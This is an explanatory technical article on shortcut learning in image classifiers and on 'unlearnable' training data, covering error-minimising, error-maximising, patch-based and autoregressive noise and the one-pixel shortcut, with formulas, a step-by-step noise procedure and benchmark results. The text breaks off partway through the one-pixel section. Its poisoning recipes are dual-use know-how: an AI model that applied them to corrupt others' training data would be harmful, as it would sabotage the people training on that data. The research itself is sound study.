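# Shortcut learning from tiny, local and frequency cues in images, and what single-pixel unlearnable data shows about it

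## Shortcuts, unlearnable data and the ways an image change can be small

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model solves its training task with a rule that has little to do with what its makers wanted it to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many such failures under this term and described shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In image classification, where a network assigns each photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, the rule may rely on the background, or on a cue as small as a single pixel, a slight blur, or a pattern of noise too faint to notice. Researchers can deliberately add such small cues to a training set, and a network trained on the altered images then does little better than guessing on normal ones.

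A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but fails when the cue it uses is absent or no longer correlated with the label. By contrast, core features are features of the depicted object, such as the shape of a cow, that stay correlated with the label outside the training set.

### Cows, grass and the limits of a test set

Cows are the standard example of shortcut learning. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can do well on the class "cow" by detecting grass, and it will then miss a cow on a beach. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs through a commercial image-tagging service. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for an animal on an alpine pasture. For one cow by the sea, its top five labels described water and beach and included no animal. For another,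 it returned "mammal" but not "cow". *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites this work as showing that deep models fail to recognise cows without grass, but three photographs are too few to establish that.

Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's movement or heat, at ten locations in the American Southwest. It got 19.06% of new pictures from those locations wrong, and 41.04% of pictures from nine locations it had never seen, with the same species in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. The scenery that was cropped out therefore cannot explain the whole gap. A rectangular crop still holds some background, and a new location also has its own camera, lighting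 and viewing angle. The mix of species was similar in the two groups of locations, so it probably does not explain the gap.

The usual test of a classifier would have missed all this. A researcher usually splits one collection at random, trains on one part and tests on the other, so whatever goes with the label in the first part also goes with it in the second. Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the right rule, and a test set with the same layout gives all three the same high score. When they moved the objects around, the accuracy of their plain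 three-layer network fell to chance, so it had learned position.

The same argument applies to text. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes it for detectors of fake news and sarcasm, where the length of a text can reveal the label and a random split leaves that cue equally strong in the training and test sets. Testing on an unfamiliar dataset does not always expose a shortcut either. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports cases in question answering where scores on other datasets were largely independent of how much a model relied on a known spurious feature. The test has to break the link between the particular cue and the label, so someone must already suspect that cue.

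Natural shortcuts like grass still appear in current work. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinarily trained classifiers often attended to hair colour in face tasks and to the background in bird tasks. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same reliance on background in large models that answer questions about pictures. Nobody knows all the cues that go with a label in natural photographs, or how strong each one is, which is why planting a cue is useful.

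### Images, networks and training

Most experiments with planted cues use CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky built with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. It contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, cat, frog and truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, with 1,000 test images per class, so random guessing scores about 10%. Most of these experiments report clean test accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered test images.

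Each CIFAR-10 image is 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a network receives an image as an array of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A change of eight brightness steps then becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

Training adjusts the weights θ of a network f so as to make its average error on the training images small:

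$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here x is an image, y is its label, and L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Training lowers the sum in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. No term in the formula refers to the object in the picture. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the grass can bring the loss equally low if both classify every training image correctly. Which rule the network learns depends on factors that are not in the formula.

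One of those matters is the architecture. Convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, over an image and replaces each value with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. If all the weights are positive, the result is a blur. A large weight in the centre with negative ones around it sharpens the image. A convolutional network stacks many layers of such filters and learns their weights in training; ResNet-18, which has eighteen layers, is the most common in this literature. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) explains that this design builds in an assumption of locality, that neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Each unit in the first layer covers only a small window of the image, and the window widens from layer to layer.

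Vision transformers assume less about images than convolutional networks do. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into square patches and gave the sequence of patches to a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer on. Such differences should affect which shortcuts a network can learn. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons, because it applies the same filters everywhere. That protection may be limited, since position is part of the one-pixel cue and convolutional networks do learn that cue.

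Spatial frequency is a second way to describe an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from slow, low-frequency waves that brighten or darken large areas to fast, high-frequency waves that alternate from one pixel to the next. Low frequencies carry broad patches of light and colour, and high frequencies carry sharp edges and fine grain. Transforms such as the discrete cosine transform used in JPEG convert pixel values into the strength of each wave and back. Convolution with a filter multiplies the strength of each frequency by a fixed factor, and a blur is a filter with smaller factors for high frequencies. But a change to a single pixel adds equally to all frequencies, so it is not concentrated in any part of the spectrum.

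The last item is adversarial training. Very small changes to an image, if someone computes them for the purpose, can make a network misclassify it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to train against the worst such change:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

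At each training step, an inner search looks for the change δ that raises the loss most within a set S of allowed changes, and the network then learns from the altered image. In the common version, S allows each of the image's 3,072 values to change by at most a fixed amount, often 8/255. The method was a defence against attacks on trained networks. It matters here because a network trained this way cannot benefit from any cue that a change within S can erase.

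### Unlearnable data

Unlearnable data are training images that someone has altered, leaving the labels correct, so that a network trained on them does badly on unaltered images. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Unlearnable Examples* as a way to protect people who post photographs online. Companies scrape such photographs for training without asking, and Yu and colleagues mention one that built face-recognition models from more than three billion of them. Huang and colleagues assume that a person alters a selfie once, before uploading it, and that it must still be usable as a profile picture. After that, the person cannot change the picture or the collector's training procedure.

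The literature is inconsistent about which party is called the defender. Huang and colleagues use the term for the person who alters the images. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, call that person the attacker and use "defender" for the party that trains on the images. The terms "data owner" and "trainer" avoid the confusion.

The owner's aim is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, write it in essentially this form:

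$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{test}}\Big[L\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

In the right-hand part, the trainer takes the altered images x + δ with their true labels y and finds the weights θ(δ) that fit them best. In the left-hand part, the owner picks the perturbations δ from a set Δ of acceptable ones so that those weights perform as badly as possible on clean test images. A perturbation is class-wise if all images of a class receive the same alteration, and sample-wise if each image has its own. Solving this problem directly is infeasible for deep networks, because evaluating a single candidate δ requires fully training a network. Researchers therefore solve an easier problem instead or guess a good cue.

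Most of the evidence below comes from three ways of making data unlearnable. Error-minimising noise, from Huang and colleagues, is a faint pattern added to the whole image and optimised to make the training loss as small as possible. The one-pixel shortcut (OPS), introduced in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), overwrites one pixel in every image, at a position and in a colour fixed for each class. Class-wise blur (CUDA), from Sadasivan and colleagues, convolves the images with a small secret filter that differs for each class. Training on CIFAR-10 images altered in any of these ways lowers a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy from about 94% to under 25%.

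All of these produce shortcuts in the sense used by Geirhos and colleagues. Some authors, such as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, use the word only for alterations that need no gradients from a network. This definition includes the single-pixel change and the blur but excludes error-minimising noise.

When a network learns a shortcut from unlearnable data, a clean test set reveals it. The cue is only in the training images, so the clean test set, as Yu and colleagues point out, counts as out-of-distribution for the trained network, and the network scores poorly. With cows and grass, the cue is in both the training and the test images, so the test score doesn't reveal the shortcut. The same would happen with unlearnable data if the trainer set aside some of the altered images for testing. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) ran a similar test in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable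 Datasets*. Their network, trained on blurred CIFAR-10 images, classified 23.25% of clean test images correctly, but 93.17% when each test image had the blur used for its class.

Unlearnable data has not fared well as protection so far. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will rely on it, partly because the methods need to alter a large share of the training set, often more than half, and partly because a published picture has to withstand every countermeasure invented later. Experiments usually alter the entire training set, but *When Priors Backfire* (2026) notes that a real collection would probably mix protected pictures with ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of such protective methods, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that either the one-pixel shortcut or the class-wise blur had been deployed.

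These datasets are still just as useful for experiments on learning, because the researcher knows exactly what the cue is, which pixels it changes and by how much, and that the original picture is still there to learn from. Wu and colleagues offer one of their altered datasets as a test of whether a training method can resist a planted shortcut.

### Three measures of a small change

All three constructions pass for small changes, but they are small in different ways. Take the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered image and the original, as a list of d numbers, with d = 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Three norms, or measures of size, are in common use:

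$$\|\delta\|_0=\text{number of nonzero entries},\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\delta_j^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|$$

The ℓ0 norm is the number of entries that change, regardless of how much each one changes. Wu and colleagues count pixels instead of entries, so their alteration has an ℓ0 size of 1, although it can change three colour values. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, however many entries change. The ℓ2 norm depends on both the number and the size of the changes, so many slight changes can have the same ℓ2 size as a few drastic ones.

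The ℓ2 norm combines how many values change with how far each one moves, so two very different changes can have almost the same norm. If noise moves each of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255, the ℓ2 norm of the change is (8/255) × √3,072, or 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 norm of √3, or 1.73. Yet the noise changes 1,024 times as many values, and the pixel change moves each of its three values about 32 times as far.

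The two norms nearly match only because CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide. For a square image N pixels wide, the noise has an ℓ2 norm of √3 × N × 8/255. When N = 32, the last two factors multiply to 256/255, so the norm is very close to √3, or 1.73, the same as for the single-pixel change. On an image 224 pixels wide, a common size for larger photographs, the same noise would have a norm of about 12.2, while the single-pixel change would stay at 1.73 and so be much smaller by comparison.

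Kim and Sandoval-Segura computed the actual sizes on CIFAR-10 by taking the difference between each altered training image and its original, then averaging over the training set. The table lists their averages below the two calculated cases.

| Alteration | Pixels it can change | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated: 8/255 on every value | all 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| Calculated: one pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
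| Measured: error-minimising noise | all 1,024 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Measured: one-pixel shortcut (OPS) | 1 | 1.07 | 0.68 |
| Measured: class-wise blur (CUDA) | all 1,024 | 6.63 | 0.54 |

Error-minimising noise uses about 86% of the maximum ℓ2 size that its limit of 8/255 allows. A cruder noise in the same comparison, made of four flat blocks of colour, reached 1.72, close to that maximum. The one-pixel shortcut stays below its own maximum of 1.73 because the pixel it overwrites is rarely the exact opposite of the new colour. The blur has by far the largest ℓ2 size of the three, at 6.63. Spread evenly, that would change every value by about 0.12, or about 30 brightness steps out of 255, which is nearly four times the limit for error-minimising noise.

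The order of the three therefore depends on the norm. The single pixel is the smallest alteration by ℓ2 but the largest by ℓ∞, at more than twenty times the 8/255 limit. Only error-minimising noise is low-amplitude in the sense that it changes every value slightly. This matters for adversarial training, which usually sets its budget in ℓ∞. A budget of 8/255 matches the full size of the error-minimising noise, but it can reverse only a small part of the change to an overwritten pixel.

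Low amplitude does not guarantee invisibility, either. Huang and colleagues adopted a limit of 8/255 on the understanding that people cannot see changes of that size. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) disputes this, citing its own images, and halves the limit to 4/255. Researchers also disagree about the single pixel. Wu and colleagues say humans cannot distinguish CIFAR-10 from a dataset that combines the pixel with faint noise, while Kim and Sandoval-Segura class both the pixel and the blur as noticeable. No norm determines whether people will notice a change, since a blur follows the edges already in the picture and can look like poor focus at a size where random noise would be obvious.

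A cue's locality and simplicity are separate from its amplitude. A cue is local if one pixel or a small patch is enough to read it, and simple if little computation is enough to turn it into a label. The strictest common standard of simplicity is linear separability, which means that a weighted sum of pixel values for each class is enough to classify the examples correctly. Error-minimising noise covers the whole image but is still simple by this standard. Yu and colleagues fitted a linear model to the noise alone, and the model assigned every pattern to the right class.

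A cue can also be local without being simple. For example, a label could depend on whether the brightness values of nine neighbouring pixels add up to an odd or an even number. Changing one of those pixels by one brightness step is enough to plant the cue, but no weighted sum of the pixel values can recover it. The one-pixel shortcut, by contrast, is both local and simple, and it also has a high amplitude.

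The blur is harder to classify. Its filter for CIFAR-10 is three pixels by three, so it acts locally, but no single pixel carries the cue, because the same filter changes the pixel values differently in every picture. A network has to compare neighbouring pixels to detect the cue. Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that the perturbations are not linearly separable, but they base this on two-dimensional plots, which are suggestive at best. Comparing neighbours is still about the easiest thing to learn for a network whose first layer consists of small filters, so in that respect a cue's simplicity depends on the network as well as the image.

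## Faint noise over the whole image

Several kinds of faint noise make training images unlearnable. One is error-minimising noise, another is made by maximising error instead, and a third is generated at random without using the images. Comparing them narrows down which property of the noise leads a network to learn it instead of the picture.

### Noise that lowers the loss

Huang and colleagues started from the way training uses an example. An image whose loss is already close to zero barely changes the weights, so they looked for noise that brings the loss of every image down to that level. They write the task as two nested minimisations:

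$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, the weights θ and the noise δ both lower the same loss, whereas adversarial training replaces the inner minimum with a maximum, so the noise raises the loss.

The data owner cannot see the network that someone will later train on the images, so the owner trains a stand-in, called a surrogate. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, their procedure runs as follows:

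1. Train the surrogate for ten steps on images with the current noise added.
2. Hold the surrogate's weights fixed and go through all the training images. For each of an image's 3,072 values, work out whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and move it by 0.8/255 in that direction. Do this twenty times, and cut back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the noisy images. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to step 1.

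Each move in step 2 has the form

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x'_t-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x'_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the size of the move and Π cuts the result back to within ε of the original image. This is projected gradient descent, the standard way to compute adversarial changes, with the sign reversed so that the loss falls.

The alternation probably works because the two parts reinforce each other. The surrogate learns a weak link between some pattern and a class, and the next adjustment to the noise strengthens that pattern in that class's images. Huang and colleagues keep the surrogate's training short between adjustments. With more training, the surrogate could lower the loss by recognising the animals and vehicles themselves, leaving less of it for the noise to reduce.

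Sample-wise noise reduces a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy to 19.93%, and class-wise noise reduces it further, to 16.42%. Huang and colleagues make the class-wise noise by accumulating one pattern per class over 20% of the training set. This takes about 10% of the time of an ordinary training run, compared with 60% for sample-wise noise. Noise made with a ResNet-18 also works on other architectures. Sample-wise noise reduces accuracy to 20.25% for a DenseNet-121 and 29.00% for a VGG-11.

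The noise has to indicate the label to do damage, as tests with random noise of the same size show. When Huang and colleagues gave each image its own random noise, the network learned normally. But when they gave all images of a class the same random pattern, the network learned normally for only about fifteen passes through the data before its accuracy on clean images collapsed.

Their original rationale, that the noise leaves "nothing" to learn, is therefore also incomplete. The loss on the noisy images is near zero only for the surrogate, which has already learned to use the noise. A new network with random weights starts with a high loss on the same images and has to learn something to reduce it, but what it learns is evidently of little use on clean images.

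### Noise that raises the loss

The opposite objective, raising the loss, also works. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on clean images, fixed its weights, and changed every training image in 250 steps to raise this network's loss, again within 8/255. They kept the correct labels and trained a new ResNet-18 on the changed images. It reached 6.25% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.56% after training on clean images and 10% for guessing.

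Accuracy below chance suggests that the network has learned something systematic but wrong. Fowl and colleagues explain this with the example of noise that makes a network mistake a dog for a cat. Such noise has to contain features that the network uses to recognise cats. If the altered image keeps the label "dog", a new network trained on it learns to associate those cat features with "dog", and then labels unaltered images of cats as dogs.

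They tested this in several ways. The new network fitted 99.99% of the altered images but classified only 6.16% of their unaltered originals correctly. When they pushed all images of a class towards one chosen wrong class, the new network confused exactly those pairs of classes on clean images. When they replaced each correct label with the wrong class that the original network predicted for the altered image, clean test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

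The rise might also come from the replacement labels, which were produced by a network trained on clean data and could pass on information from that data. To check, Fowl and colleagues used the same network to label photographs of house numbers and trained on those. This did not give comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the altered images themselves must contain useful features. Of the explanations proposed for the faint noises, this one has the best support. It makes error-maximising noise a special case, because the correct label is attached to features that normally indicate another class, whereas error-minimising noise adds a pattern that indicates the correct class.

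The choice of wrong class matters more when a dataset has many classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, noise that only raised the loss lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while noise that pushed each class towards its own assigned wrong class lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that noise without a target class pushes most images towards a few classes, so it carries little information about the true label.

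Huang and colleagues had earlier concluded that error-maximising noise did not stop a network from learning when each image had its own noise. They used 20 moves per image, and Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, attribute the different outcomes to the number of moves. That may not be the whole explanation, because Fowl and colleagues also obtained effective noise from a single-move attack, and they applied random image transformations while computing their noise.

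### What a linear model can read from the noise

Error-minimising and error-maximising noise have opposite objectives, but a linear model can fit both. Yu and colleagues fitted a linear model to error-minimising noise, then repeated the test on error-maximising noise and on noise from two other methods: DeepConfuse, which trains a second network to generate the noise, and Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks, which use a mathematical approximation of very wide networks.

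| What the model was fitted to | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-maximising noise, no target class | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Error-maximising noise, with target class | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These accuracies were measured on the examples the models were fitted to, so they include some memorisation. But the linear model had the same number of weights when it was fitted to the clean images, and it reached only half. The networks used to compute the noise could also explain the result, since most such networks are piecewise linear functions of the image. Yu and colleagues replaced the piecewise linear component with a smooth curve, and the linear model still fitted the new noise with at least 92.7%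 accuracy.

None of this establishes that linear separability causes the damage, because the methods in the table also share other features, including the use of a network to compute the noise. To isolate the effect of separability, Yu and colleagues made linearly separable noise directly.

### Synthetic noise and the patch step

To make the noise for a CIFAR-10 image, Yu and colleagues start with a list of 25 random numbers, which is a point in 25-dimensional space. A cube in that space has more than 33 million corners. They give each class a different corner and scatter the points for its images around it. They also stretch the cloud of points differently for each class. As long as the corners are far enough apart, a flat boundary separates any two classes.

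They turn the 25 numbers into noise by arranging them in a five-by-five grid, repeating each number over a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, and cropping the resulting 40 × 40 image to 32 × 32. They then scale the noise down to an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.30, below the maximum for error-minimising noise. The result is a faint pattern of flat squares.

Training on images with this noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 13.5% and a DenseNet-121's from 95.0% to 10.6%. A VGG-11 still reached 28.3%. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a somewhat smaller drop, to 25.75%, for a ResNet-18 trained on the published dataset. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took under three seconds without a graphics processor. With one, error-minimising noise took about 3,500 seconds and error-maximising noise about 4,100. A shortcut can therefore be produced without a surrogate model or the content of the pictures.

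Repeating the numbers over patches is essential. When Yu and colleagues used the same method but drew a separate number for every pixel value, clean accuracy stayed high under ordinary training. Ordinary training includes data augmentation, in which the trainer randomly crops the images and mirrors some of them at each pass, so the network sees many versions of each picture. On CIFAR-10, a crop usually shifts the picture by up to four pixels.

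A shift of one pixel disrupts noise in which neighbouring values are unrelated, because each position then takes the value of the position next to it. A weighted sum that separated the classes before the shift no longer does. If the noise is made of uniform patches eight pixels wide, a sideways shift of one pixel leaves seven-eighths of the values unchanged, and a shift of four pixels leaves half. Yu and colleagues call this similarity between neighbouring values local correlation and point out that natural images have it too. It also suits convolutional filters, which can detect the edge of a patch wherever it lies.

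This result limits the claim that linear separability is sufficient. The noise without patches was also linearly separable, but it failed. The noise that reaches the network after augmentation has to be easy to separate.

Local correlation isn't strictly necessary either. A single fixed pattern per class can survive shifts without it, because the network sees the same pattern in thousands of images, but the effect is fragile. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared a pattern of unrelated pixel values with a grid of sixteen flat blocks, both scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1, using ordinary crops and flips in training. The two were almost equally harmful to a ResNet-18, which reached 18.45% accuracy with the unrelated values and 15.75% with the blocks. But a VGG-19 learned almost normally with the unrelated values, reaching 81.98%,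 and reached only 19.86% with the blocks. When the noise was halved in size, the ResNet-18 recovered to 93.76% with the unrelated values but only to 47.35% with the blocks.

### Noise that a linear model cannot read

The main contribution of that 2022 paper is a noise that a linear model cannot classify. In autoregressive noise, each value is a fixed combination of the values before it:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_px_{t-p}$$

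All images in a class share the coefficients β, and the starting values are random for each image. So the noise differs from image to image but follows the same rule within a class.

A row of five pixels is enough to show how this works. In this example, each value in class A is the average of the two before it. In class B, each value is 1.5 times the previous one minus half of the one before that. A filter with the weights 0.5, 0.5 and −1 slides along the row, adding half of each of two neighbouring values and subtracting the value that follows.

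| Class | Starting values | Resulting row | Filter output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4 | 8, 4, 6, 5, 5.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | −2, 6 | −2, 6, 2, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 8, 4 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 4, 2, 1 |

The two rows from class A differ at every position, while the first row and the row from class B start with the same values. Yet the filter gives zero everywhere on class A but not on class B, because it uses class A's rule to predict each value from the previous two and then subtracts the actual value.

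Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do the same in two dimensions. They fill the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slide a 3 × 3 window from left to right and top to bottom, computing the bottom-right value from the other eight. Each class has three such rules, one per colour. They then cut off the random rows and columns and scale the noise to an ℓ2 norm of 1. The eight coefficients of each rule add up to one, so the matching filter also gives zero on flat areas of a photograph, and the picture does not interfere with the cue there.

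To show how simple the noise is, they classified it with a network whose weights they set by hand, without training. Its convolutional layer has ten filters, one for each class. For each filter, the network keeps the largest positive output anywhere in the image, and a final layer subtracts that number from one. The filter that matches the noise gives zero, so its class gets the highest score. The network correctly classified all the test noise, which consisted of 5,000 patterns for each of ten rules. They call it a three-layer network because they count the step that picks the largest output, but only two of its layers contain weights.

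As a shortcut, the noise is at least as effective as the others. It lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.62% to 11.75%. Halving the size of the noise raised accuracy only to 14.28%, whereas halving error-minimising noise raised it from 26.94% to 48.07%. Scaling the noise does not affect the rule, since zero times any factor is still zero. The search for ten sets of coefficients took about eleven hours on one processor, but the same sets also worked on photographs of house numbers and on a third dataset with larger images.

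The noise also reduced a vision transformer's accuracy to 19.66%, the lowest among the six kinds of noise compared. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the noise with convolution in mind. A possible reason is that a transformer first applies the same weights to every patch of the image, which is enough to compare neighbouring pixels within a patch.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) repeated the linear test of Yu and colleagues with more kinds of noise. The linear model fitted autoregressive noise with 39.58% accuracy, clean images with 53.88%, and all the other kinds of noise with nearly 100%. Noise can therefore act as a shortcut without being linearly separable.

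The sign of the noise explains most of the linear model's failure. The random starting values are as likely to be negative as positive, so each pattern in a class is as likely as its negative. A linear model scores each class with a weighted sum plus a constant, and negating the pattern changes the sign of the sums but not the constants. The model can therefore classify both a pattern and its negative correctly only in the class with the largest constant. In each of the other nine classes, it can be right about at most one of the two. Without memorisation, its accuracy can't exceed 55%, however long it trains.

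Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that simplicity describes effective noise better than linear separability does. This fits both the autoregressive noise and the patch experiment if "simple" means simple for the particular network and after augmentation. But the claim is less precise, because one can test linear separability on the noise alone, while nobody has given a comparable test for simplicity that covers every architecture.

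### Noise from linear classifiers alone

The most direct use of the linear account dates from January 2026. Liu and colleagues make noise with a linear classifier as the only surrogate, a method they call Perturbation-Induced Linearization. They first train the classifier on the clean images. Then they adjust a perturbation δ for each image to minimise

$$\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_{\mathrm{lin}}(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

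The left-hand term is small when the classifier predicts the correct class from δ alone. The right-hand term is small when the classifier gives every class the same probability after δ is subtracted from the image. The weight λ is 0.9, so the left-hand term dominates. The published image is x − δ, and no value changes by more than 8/255.

The classifier is linear, so its score for the published image is its score for the original minus its score for δ. Subtracting δ removes evidence for the correct class, but it also adds the pattern −δ to the image. A network trained on such images can learn to associate that pattern with the label.

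The noise for CIFAR-10 takes about 41 seconds to make, compared with about 1,650 seconds for error-minimising noise on the same equipment. It lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77% and a ResNet-50's from 89.54% to 20.32%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, a ResNet-18's accuracy falls from 72.70% to 2.11%. Evidently, even noise that depends on the content of each image can be made without a deep surrogate.

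Liu and colleagues also tested whether networks use the noise. They added noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images and measured how often the network predicted the class the noise came from. A network trained on the team's own noise did so 96.36% of the time, and one trained on autoregressive noise did so 99.52% of the time, so the picture hardly affected the answer. They also report relatively high accuracy for error-minimising noise and the synthetic patches. This is much more direct evidence of a shortcut than a low score on clean images, which could also come from a network that learned nothing.

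One exception is a variant of error-minimising noise made with an adversarially trained surrogate. It scored only 17.97% in this test, even though a linear model separates it almost perfectly. The networks trained on it apparently did not learn a rule that carries over from one image to another. So even when a linear model can separate the noise, a deep network may not use it in the same way.

Liu and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that unlearnable data works by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. They measure linearity indirectly, by how much accuracy a network loses under a simple attack that changes every pixel value by a fixed amount in one step. This attack should work better on more linear networks. For each of eight methods, they altered half of the training set and compared the resulting networks with networks trained on clean data. At a step of 1/255, all eight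 methods increased the loss of accuracy, by between 9.60 and 25.44 percentage points.

The pattern is consistent, but it is a weak measure of linearity, because a network that has learned to rely on faint noise should be sensitive to faint changes whether or not it has become more linear. Autoregressive noise caused the second-largest increase, 25.15 points, although it is the one noise that a linear model cannot use. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these networks become fragile than that they become linear.

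Liu and colleagues also consider training sets in which only some images carry noise. They assume that the clean and the altered images push the weights in perpendicular directions on average. If a fraction α of the images is altered, one small training step of size η then changes the loss on the clean images by

$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\big\|\nabla_\theta L_c(\theta)\big\|^2$$

where L_c is the average loss on the clean images. The altered images drop out of the formula except through their share of the data, so they neither help nor hinder learning from the rest. This agrees with most measurements. Huang and colleagues found that a network trained on the clean fifth of CIFAR-10 reached 84.30%, and 86.85% when they added the other four-fifths with sample-wise noise. The assumption seems to fail when clean images are very scarce. With 5% clean data, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured an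 average of 74.97% without the altered images and 62.69% with autoregressive ones added, though the second figure varied a good deal between runs.

### How the field now sorts these methods

By May 2026, Zhang and colleagues had proposed a classification of these methods. Error-based methods compute the noise by raising or lowering a surrogate's loss. Distribution-based methods, which Zhang and colleagues call shortcuts, don't use gradients. They include the one-pixel shortcut, class-wise blur, the synthetic patches and autoregressive noise. Representation-based methods move a network's internal description of an image away from that of the original or towards that of a chosen target image.

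The classification records how someone makes the noise, so it is useful for comparing how much work each method takes and what access a data owner needs. It is less useful for understanding what a trained network learns. Error-minimising noise and the synthetic patches are in different groups, although both are linearly separable and networks use both as labels. The patches and autoregressive noise are in the same group, although only the patches are linearly separable. Zhang and colleagues also list the patches and autoregressive noise as class-wise, but in the papers that introduced them, every image has its own noise.

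Perturbation-Induced Linearization is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues count it as error-minimising, and its formula does minimise a loss. But that loss is computed on the perturbation, which the method then subtracts from the image. For the linear surrogate, the published image therefore contains less evidence for the correct class than the original did, and in that respect the method is closer to error-maximising noise.

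## One pixel per image

The kinds of noise discussed so far spread a faint change over the whole image. The one-pixel shortcut (OPS) completely overwrites one of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and leaves the rest unchanged. It does at least as much damage as error-minimising noise, so a cue does not have to be widespread or faint for a network to learn it instead of the picture.

### Choosing the pixel

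For each class, Wu and colleagues look for a position and a colour that would make a large difference in nearly every image of the class. They consider all 32 × 32 positions and eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue each have the value 0 or 1. These are black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan, so each class has 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 candidates. Painting colour c at position p changes an image x by a total of

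$$d_{p,c}(x)=\sum_{j\in\{R,G,B\}}\big|x_j(p)-c_j\big|$$

where x_j(p) is the pixel's original value in colour channel j. The score of a candidate is the mean of this change over the class, divided by its variance:

$$\text{score}_k(p,c)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in D_k}\,d_{p,c}(x)}{\operatorname{Var}_{x\in D_k}\,d_{p,c}(x)}$$

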